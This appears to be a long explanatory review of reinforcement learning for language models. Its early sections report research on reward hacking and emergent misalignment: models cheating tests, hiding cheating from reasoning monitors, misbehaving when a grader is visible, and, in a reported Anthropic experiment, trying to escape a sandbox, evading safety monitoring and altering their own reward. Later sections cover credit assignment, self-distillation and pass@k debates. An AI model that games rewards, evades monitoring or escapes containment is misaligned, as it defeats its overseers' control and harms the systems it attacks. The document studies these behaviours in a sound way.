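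In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models trained on coding tasks from the company's own RL training. Models that learned to exploit the tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. Later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour in some contexts but not in others.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed this up outside a company's production training. The title of their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggests a weaker or less consistent effect.

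*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) shows how researchers can separate the effect of cheating from the effect of RL. Its environment (a set of tasks with the software and scoring rule needed to train on them) has 103 programming problems whose tests the researchers deliberately made wrong. A correct program fails, but a model can still pass by storing the expected outputs or by ending the program before the tests run. The researchers trained some copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in this environment and others in a version with the loopholes closed. If only the first group misbehaves elsewhere, the loopholes are the likely cause. They repeated the training four or five times per condition, which matters because a model can find or miss a loophole by luck in a single RL run.

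### Anthropic's experiment with its own faulty tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported an experiment on training tasks that the company had actually used. The report came after Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The Japanese technology outlet ITmedia gave the details in *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026).

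In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in the RL training of Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. In April, it stopped changing its RL environments for about a month and reviewed all of them. More than 10% of the environments had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings.

To learn how such environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments where the company had seen reward hacking or judged it possible. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its sandbox (the isolated system meant to contain it), attacked internal systems and other organizations' infrastructure, and evaded safety monitoring. It also altered its own reward function, which Anthropic's earlier model had almost never done. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as badly.

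This is stronger evidence than a list of incidents, because Anthropic could compare the model before and after the extra training. But that training gave the model additional practice at long technical tasks as well as rewards for cheating at them. Training another copy on the same 80 environments with the loopholes closed would separate the two effects, as in the Llama experiment. Even if a model alters the reward function, that doesn't settle the dispute over Turner's forecast, since the model might do it only as another way to pass the task.

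The blog essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that the model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, was no worse than ordinary Claude Opus on safety tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" when urged. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

Betley's models misbehaved in ordinary conversation, while Hacker Opus mostly did so when it expected a grade. The difference may come from the training data. The insecure-code examples include no grader, so malice is a natural explanation for the assistant's behaviour. RL on faulty tasks rewards cheating where there is a score to gain, so a model can learn to cheat there without changing its other behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found that RL increased attention to the grader in particular, which fits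 this explanation.

This pattern is less alarming than a model that turns malicious everywhere, but harder to catch, because a safety test that resembles a friendly conversation would miss it. Much paid work also resembles a graded task, since companies run automatic tests on code and ask agents to meet numerical targets.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding cheating, but developers cannot find every loophole in advance. They can also penalize cheating that shows in a model's written reasoning, but Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that this can teach the model to conceal its cheating.

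Inoculation prompting is an attempt to limit what a model learns from cheating, on the assumption that some cheating will earn rewards. The developer changes the training prompts by adding a sentence that permits or requests the cheating. Training is otherwise unchanged, so cheating still earns a reward. The developer leaves the sentence out when people use the model.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tests a wide range of instructions. The most permissive says "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this will help the developers understand their environments. A milder one says that the only goal is to pass the grading script. At the other extreme, an instruction warns that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would use such tricks. A model rewarded for cheating under that warning is practicing behavior it has been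 told is a sign of dangerous misalignment.

The permissive wording may help partly because storing test results is obedient when the user asks for it, but deceptive when it goes against the user's wishes. If training makes a whole character more probable, reinforcing an obedient character is safer than reinforcing a deceptive one.

Another reason is that training has less to change when the instruction is present. Suppose a model would cheat in 0.1% of attempts without the instruction and 90% with it, and training raises the rate to 99%. Training has to multiply the odds of cheating by almost 100,000 if the rate starts at 0.1%, but only by 11 if it starts at 90%. Because the model itself needs to change less, the cheating should become rare again once the instruction is removed.

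Inoculation prompting does work on standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) applied it to three sets of bad examples: insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, and obvious lies. In each case it prevented the general misconduct that otherwise appeared. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found it effective in RL experiments, where it did better than an alternative that prepares the model in an earlier stage of training. Adding instructions to every prompt raised misconduct most in the untreated model and hardly at all in the one with inoculation prompting.

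Permission to cheat seems to protect a model better when it comes in an instruction attached to the task than when the model has only read in general that cheating is acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. One of them retells the story of the circling boat as the start of a useful craft. The documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment when it later learned to cheat.

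### Misconduct that returns with the right cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting and two other remedies can leave the bad behavior in place but hidden. They call this conditional misalignment, because the model behaves well until a prompt contains a cue from its training.

In their simplest demonstration, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers when asked "How do I make a quick buck?", but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked the same question about the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a question about boredom on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. It was only 1.4% for a question about a seafood dinner party, which could be chance.

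They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. With 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-string prompts was still 22.3%. Diluting the insecure code made the misalignment much harder to notice but did little to reduce it when the prompt asked for a Python string. Further training on 10,000 good conversations did not remove it either.

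A small share of bad training is clearly no guarantee of safety, which weakens the defense that faulty tasks are only a small part of real training. Some misconduct still appeared when the cue was present, even with insecure code making up only 5% of the examples. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its environments, though the two percentages are not directly comparable, because many of those problems may have taught the model nothing bad.

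With inoculation prompting, the cue is the inoculating sentence or something like it. Repeating the sentence brought the misconduct back, as did harmless sentences of a similar form, and even a sentence with the opposite meaning could do so. A developer who trains with "cheating is allowed here" and then tells the finished model "cheating is not allowed here" might therefore trigger cheating. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when they put the model into an internal state closer to the one the inoculating sentence produced. That similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did, so a developer cannot find all the risky prompts by looking for similar words.

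In real RL, the model learns from its own answers and reasons before answering, and both features should make the problem smaller. Dubiński and colleagues found that each generally reduced the hidden misconduct without eliminating it. But they tested the features separately and in supervised training, whereas Anthropic's RL combines them. Their results are a good reason to test an inoculated model with many kinds of prompts, but they don't justify dropping the method, because the misconduct was usually rarer even when the cue was present.

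### Whether the experiments were built to find the effect

A sceptic can point out that most of these researchers set out to produce bad behavior. In the Llama experiment, honest programs could not pass the altered tests. Anthropic chose 80 environments because they were faulty, and Betley's models were trained only on insecure code. These results may be weak evidence about a model that encounters an occasional loophole among thousands of sound tasks.

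Dubiński and colleagues concede that their set-up is "small-scale and artificial". They respond that real training is likely to dilute bad examples, and their experiments show that dilution can hide misconduct instead of preventing it. Anthropic's experiment used existing environments, although they were selected for the experiment. The o3 checkpoints are the best reply to sceptics, because OpenAI was training that model to be capable and its preference for the grader grew anyway.

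These replies show that the effect can happen in realistic conditions, but not how large it usually is. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's released models did not behave nearly as badly in the simulations as the model trained on the 80 environments, even though more than a tenth of its production environments turned out to have problems. This comparison favors defenders of reward training, because it suggests that the usual share of flawed environments does much less harm than a concentrated set of them.

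The comparison is less reassuring because Anthropic's released models have also broken into real systems. After examining these cases, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It could not identify a single root cause. Flaws in the tests contributed. According to ITmedia, the models had been told that they had no internet access when they did, and in some cases a real website had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that contradicted their first assumption, which is a different fault from chasing a score. This tendency is weaker in its newer models, and Anthropic hypothesizes that better training environments, including those for RL, are the reason.

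## How little a pass-or-fail reward tells the model

A model may learn very little even from a reward it cannot cheat. Karpathy made this complaint to Patel in October 2025, in *AGI is still a decade away*. In his example of RL, the model makes perhaps 100 attempts at a mathematics problem, and three reach the right answer. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three, including any wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work produces only one mark, which is applied to every step.

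In the same interview Karpathy called RL "terrible", but he added that "everything that we had before it is much worse", by which he meant imitating people. He wants better training signals rather than a return to imitation. With RL, a model can improve on problems that have checkable answers without a worked solution to copy, and it may find solutions that no person would have thought of.

### Deciding which steps deserve the credit

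The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a later result. GRPO doesn't address it, because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. In Karpathy's example, that advantage is +5.69 in the three correct attempts and −0.18 in the other 97.

Training can still discourage false starts overall. Suppose the model takes a particular wrong turn in 30% of its attempts and succeeds in 20% of those, compared with 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 34%, so the success rate of attempts with the wrong turn is 14 points below average. Training reinforces the wrong turn in the one-fifth of those attempts that succeed, but discourages it on balance.

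It takes about 33 attempts containing the wrong turn for its effect to stand out clearly from chance, because luck moves the result of a single attempt by about 40 points, nearly three times as much as the wrong turn does. If the wrong turn lowered the success rate by only one point, it would take about 18,000 attempts. Karpathy is right that the signal is noisy, especially for small mistakes.

A pass-or-fail reward does not consistently discourage steps that neither help nor hurt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) includes a chemistry answer from a model trained with GRPO. The answer is 5,549 tokens long, contains "Wait" 25 times, repeats one calculation four times and ends with the wrong option. It is one hand-picked answer, but it looks like what Karpathy's argument predicts.

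### The information in a pass or a fail

Credit assignment concerns how training spreads the mark over the steps. The mark also contains little information to begin with. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p = 0.5$ this is exactly 1. At $p = 0.01$, a pass is a big surprise worth 6.6 bits, but it comes once in 100 attempts, and each failure is worth only about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08. If the question has a single right answer, to which the model gives a 1% chance, showing it that answer provides the full 6.6 bits every time.

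| Pass rate | Average bits from a pass-or-fail result, at most | Bits from seeing the answer | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 | 100,000 |

A pass-or-fail result carries almost half a bit of information or more at any pass rate from 10% to 90%. That range covers most of an ordinary linear scale, but progress on a hard task tends to come in multiples. If each tenfold gain in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, as the scaling laws of pre-training suggest, then a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 needs five such gains, and the reward is informative only during the last one.

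*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the update rule. When the pass rate $p$ is low, estimating even one component of the update reliably can take about $1/p$ attempts. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 10 million tokens.

Karpathy ran into this problem in his early years at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started without a language model, so it mostly pressed keys at random and almost never earned a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, whose pre-training lets the agents succeed often enough to learn from rewards.

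### Ord's comparison with pre-training

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares the information available per token in pre-training and in reinforcement learning. An untrained model needs about 16 bits to identify one token among the 50,000 to 100,000 in its vocabulary. Once it has learned how common each token is, it needs about 11. Late in pre-training, when the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, Ord puts the figure at about 3.

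In RL, the model has to finish an attempt before it learns anything. Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for a reasoning problem, which fits the average in the Olmo 3 run. For the long software tasks that METR uses, he guesses a million. One bit per attempt is then at most 0.0001 bits per token for the reasoning problem and 0.000001 for the software task.

Ord checks his estimate of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he assumes has a trillion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, it could store 3 bits per token. But Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has room for only about 0.07 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, so it can't have kept 3 bits from each, however much information the text contained.

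| | Attempts of 10,000 tokens | Attempts of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Most that RL can offer per token | 0.0001 bits | 0.000001 bits |
| Pre-training's lead at 3 bits per token | 30,000 times | 3 million times |
| Pre-training's lead at 0.07 bits per token | 700 times | 70,000 times |

The last row favors RL because it compares what a model can store from pre-training with the most that RL could supply, yet the gap is still enormous.

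### Whether few bits mean little learning

Ord himself warns against reading too much into these ratios. They compare the most a model could learn from each kind of training, and it may learn less from either. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while much of the information in pre-training is the exact wording of things like hasty comments on a discussion board.

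According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, so the correctness reward supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. On Ord's figure, fewer than two million tokens of text, perhaps fifteen novels, would supply as much. Yet during the run the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain nobody would expect from training on fifteen more novels.

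A few bits can change a model's behavior a lot when they select among things it can already do. Suppose a model checks its answer by a second method in one attempt out of 1,000. Selecting that habit takes about 10 bits, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. Teaching the same habit to a program that knew no mathematics would take far more.

Developers also avoid the pass rates in the table that give the least information. Microsoft AI trains only on problems with a pass rate between 10% and 80%, so each attempt carries at least 0.47 bits, though the company has to run attempts to find those problems. Larger groups of attempts also help because they are more likely to include a success. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains a success only 15% of the time, while a group of 128 does so 72% of the time. However, the extra attempts use more tokens, so the information per token stays the same.

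Partial credit can give the model more information than a pass-or-fail reward, which carries at most 1 bit. A score for how many of ten tests a program passes carries up to 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Partial credit also means that training can reward programs that are mostly right but unusable, such as a payroll date function that passes most of its tests but is wrong in leap years.

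Ord's ratios therefore give good reason to think that RL takes a lot of compute, but little reason to think it can't achieve much. They matter most for very long tasks. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says that a model trained to run month-long projects would learn one bit a month.

### Estimating success before the end

One established remedy is a value function, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished attempt. Sutskever used chess to explain it to Patel. A player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know something went wrong. Similarly, a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach and finds it hopeless could learn at once not to choose that approach next time.

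Each stretch of work then earns credit equal to the change in the predicted chance of success. Suppose the value function puts that chance at 40% initially, 15% after a false start, and 45% after the model switches to another idea. A correct final answer raises it to 100%, so the three stretches earn −0.25, +0.30 and +0.55. Training discourages the false start even though the attempt succeeded, which is what Karpathy found missing.

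A value function, which predicts the final result from a partial attempt, learns from the same final marks as the model, so it adds no new information about the task. It makes better use of each mark by pooling them across many attempts, but it has to be accurate. PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a value function alongside the model, which takes extra computing. In the interview, Patel also mentioned DeepSeek's point that the range of possible partial attempts is so wide that predicting the result from one may be hard to learn. In coding, for example, a model may follow a wrong idea for a while and then turn back.

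Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He offered no experiment in support, so his reply is a prediction. He also said that anything a developer can do with a value function is possible without one, only more slowly. On that view, poor credit assignment wastes computing power but doesn't limit what RL can eventually teach.

### Grading every step

Developers can also have each step graded as the model works. Karpathy said this is hard because a half-finished solution can't be checked against a known answer, as a final answer can. Companies therefore ask another language model to judge the steps, but such judges have billions of parameters and many blind spots. Karpathy thinks that training against one may work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

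Karpathy gave an example in which a model's reward on math problems suddenly jumped to a perfect score. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training data had contained no such string, and the judge gave it full marks. A developer can add the string to that data with a score of zero, but the new judge will still give high scores to some other bad answers. Karpathy thought that each round of retraining would probably make those answers harder to find, though he wasn't certain.

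For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used no neural reward model to score either final answers or individual reasoning steps, because it had seen models hack such reward models during large-scale RL and because retraining them was costly. It did use reward models for general questions in R1's last round of RL, but it added their preference scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking.

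The limited information in a pass-or-fail reward is partly a safeguard. Checking an answer against a known one yields at most one bit, but that bit is hard to fake. A judge that scores every step provides more information but also gives the model far more to exploit.

### Learning from the error message

When a program fails, the error message usually gives the type of error (such as division by zero), the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. Ordinary RLVR replaces all this with a reward of zero. Hübotter and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is this loss of information, not RL itself.

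A stronger model could turn such details into a grade for each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* proposes using such a teacher because RL provides a fixed number of bits per attempt, however long the attempt is. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) suggests using sparse rewards to train models that can explore and find better behavior, and a teacher's per-token grades to compress that behavior into a smaller model. But a company training the strongest model available has no stronger teacher.

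Hübotter and colleagues use the model as its own teacher. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

1. The model answers a question several times. Asked for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, it writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`.
2. The environment returns feedback, in this case "Don't include n." On coding tasks the feedback is an error message or a failed test. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the program adds that solution.
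3. The program shows the same model the question together with the feedback, and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. The model writes no new text, so this step is cheap.
4. Tokens that have become less probable get a negative advantage, and tokens that have become more probable get a positive one.
5. Training moves the model toward these revised probabilities for the question alone, so that it no longer needs the feedback.

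With $q$ for the question and $f$ for the feedback, the advantage of a possible token $\hat y$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(\hat y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid q, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid q, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the model gave the plus sign after "n" a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 5%, and the feedback swaps these probabilities. The plus sign then gets an advantage of $\ln(0.05/0.9) \approx -2.89$, and the bracket, which the model never wrote, gets +2.89. The word "range", whose probability falls from 98% to 97%, gets −0.01. If two of eight attempts had passed, the version of GRPO used for comparison would have given every token in this answer the same advantage of −0.25.

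On 131 contest problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO raised it to 41.2%, and SDPO reached that score with a quarter as many attempts. Both methods trained the model on these same problems, and half of the tests used for the final scores had already supplied feedback during training. The comparison between the methods is therefore fair, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would work on unfamiliar problems.

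SDPO can improve on GRPO even when the environment returns only a pass or a fail. On science questions and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues gave the model its own successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better in biology. Since SDPO received no extra information from outside, its lead here came from better use of the same pass-or-fail results. In another test, on the coding problems, they averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per attempt, which removed the token-by-token credit. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so richer feedback and finer credit each help.

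The method depends on the model recognizing its mistake once the feedback points to it, which small models often can't do. SDPO barely improved on GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

### Written criticism, and what it costs

Many tasks produce no error messages, but someone can still comment on the answer. Song and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter model criticize the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the smaller model then tried again. One of their methods trains the smaller model to give the improved answer on the first attempt, and another trains it to predict the criticism.

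On Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, GRPO reached 37%, and the two methods reached 80% and 88%. On the 2024 AIME, the best result was 8.8%, compared with 5.8% for GRPO, or about one more problem out of 30. The first method did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the criticism mattered. However, a model about 30 times larger wrote the criticism, and part of the gain may simply come from a stronger model's teaching.

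Copying a better-informed teacher can also backfire. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that a step of the kind SDPO takes can lower the average reward even when the teacher is better than the student. A small example with invented probabilities shows how:

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After an SDPO-type step | After a DistIL-type step |
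|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 45% | 6.8% | 9% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 50% | 5% | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| Bad | 0 | 45% | 50% | 49.7% | 45.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.285 | 0.318 |

The SDPO-type step multiplies each answer's probability by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, raised to a power (here 0.1), then rescales the total to 100%. The mediocre answer has the lowest ratio and loses the most. Most of what it loses goes to the bad answer, because that answer was already common. If the teacher stayed fixed, repeated steps would eventually make the student match it, but in self-distillation the teacher usually changes along with the student.

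Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, instead moves each probability part of the way to the teacher's, here a tenth of the way. It adapts DAgger, an older form of imitation in which an expert advises the learner on situations the learner has reached. DistIL also uses later disagreements with the teacher to adjust the early choices that led to them, which SDPO's token-by-token updates don't do. In a rerun of the LiveCodeBench comparison, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. Most of DistIL's improvement over GRPO therefore came from using the feedback, which SDPO also does.

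SDPO's answers are on average less than a third as long as GRPO's and use "Wait" and "Hmm" far less often. That seems to fix the rambling in the chemistry answer, but it may also make the model worse at catching its errors. Agrawal and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that self-distillation can harm reasoning by suppressing a model's expressions of uncertainty. In October 2025, Karpathy said he had seen no convincing demonstration of such ideas at the scale of a leading company. These 2026 experiments don't provide one, since none of the models trained in them has more than about 8 billion parameters.

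Agrawal and colleagues also tested the case where pass-or-fail rewards carry no information. They collected 738 hard mathematics problems, including some that a small Qwen3 model had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO left the two models they trained where they had started, because every attempt earned the same reward. DistIL, with written solutions as feedback, raised the smaller model's score on the 2025 AIME from 50.3% to 55.3%. Plain imitation of written solutions lowered the score to 43.1%, which supports Karpathy's remark that the older method was worse. But DistIL also needed written solutions, and the main attraction of RL was that developers could do without them.

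## Whether reward training adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable

Two small models trained with GRPO learned nothing from problems on which every attempt failed. Some critics think reward training in general is limited in this way, making a model more reliable at what the base model could already do but adding no new abilities. To test this claim, researchers have to give the base model many attempts at each problem, because one attempt is likely to miss anything it can do only occasionally.

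### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. After RL, the model has a 90% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The base model's pass@k is then $1 - 0.98^k$, and the trained model's is $0.6\,(1 - 0.1^k)$.

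| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. But after 46 or more attempts, the base model has solved more of the problems than the trained model, and training has left the model unable to solve 40% of them.

In practice, researchers draw a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

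$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%. Counting all the pairs makes the result depend less on luck than drawing one pair at random.

### The finding that base models catch up

Most later work on the question responds to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9%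 more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

Yue and colleagues also followed the 7-billion-parameter model through a GRPO run on 2,000 olympiad-style problems, testing it on those and on 821 others that it had not trained on:

| Stage | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
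| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Results on individual problems fit the same pattern. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model failed on four that the starting model could solve and solved one new one.

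Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of RLVR models stays within the bounds of the base model. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have produced them itself, but they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, so some kinds of training can take a model beyond the base model's limits.

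*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar but less absolute result. After RLVR, models gained verified solutions to some questions but lost them for others, and the losses outnumbered the gains.

### Lucky guesses and short training

One objection to these comparisons is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024.

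Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They then removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Among the hardest of those left, the base model had a sound solution for five of six and the trained model for four of six. The programming results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models caught up with the trained ones there too.

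Reading a few dozen solutions doesn't rule out errors in the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The paper reports that the base version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. These answers inflate pass@k most when $k$ is large, because one right answer in hundreds of attempts is then enough. However, the reasoning was judged by an 8-billion-parameter model, which can miss errors or flag errors that aren't there.

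Yue and colleagues' own results also include exceptions. They compared six RL methods after a fairly short training run. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all six RL-trained models solved between one and six more problems than the base model when given 256 attempts at each. That margin is too small to prove that RL added anything, but the result does not support the claim that RL always shrinks the range of problems a model can solve.

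A different objection is that the training was too short. In the 450-step run, the model made about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems that its base model could not, even with extensive sampling.

The steady fall in pass@256 in the table above is only weak evidence to the contrary, because the run didn't test longer training on fresh problems. Its 450 steps of 128 problems each amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems and by only three on the others, because the model was increasingly learning the training set.

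*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers took problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them during ordinary RLVR. Some became solvable, even though overtraining was expected to lower pass@256 on the whole set. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's, whereas training on easier problems could lower it. A model with a 1% success rate fails eight times in a row 92% of the time, so many of the problems with no success in eight attempts were probably solvable with more attempts.

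The retest of failed problems also has a weakness, because some of the newly solvable problems may be ones the base model had failed by chance. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all 256. It would then have a 63% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts without any training.

### Experiments in which researchers know the pre-training

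Nobody outside the company that built a commercial base model can tell whether RL taught the model a new method or made it use one it had already learned from the pre-training text. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that needed two to ten operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An attempt counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out most lucky guesses.

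On problems with up to ten operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to improve. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. These training problems were just beyond what pre-training had covered, but the base model could still solve some of them. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's edge of competence. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much harder.

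A second experiment used the same arithmetic in two settings, such as counting animals in zoos and counting teachers in schools. Pre-training covered the first setting thoroughly but included only the simplest, two-operation problems from the second. RL carried the model's skill over to the second setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when those simple problems made up 1% of the pre-training data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

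Zhang and colleagues argue from these results that studies disagree because they tested different kinds of tasks. Yue and colleagues, they say, used mathematics and programming, which pre-training already covers well, while the studies that found new abilities used unfamiliar artificial tasks. This explanation fits MATH500, where the base model solved 96% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each. It fits the olympiad problems less well, because the base model left about a third of them unsolved and RL still didn't help. Those problems may have been too hard for the model to learn from, which would be consistent with the theory, but nobody can confirm this without knowing what Qwen2.5's pre-training data contained.

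Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a language in which they could check every step a model took. It had 20 symbols and rules for replacing strings. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol, and its pre-training data contained only steps that applied one rule at a time. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short to write out every step of the harder problems. To solve those, the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

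The base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems, and none of the 32 hardest, with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. Early in training, its answers mostly applied one rule at a time, but partway through they began to rely more on shortcuts that combined several rules.

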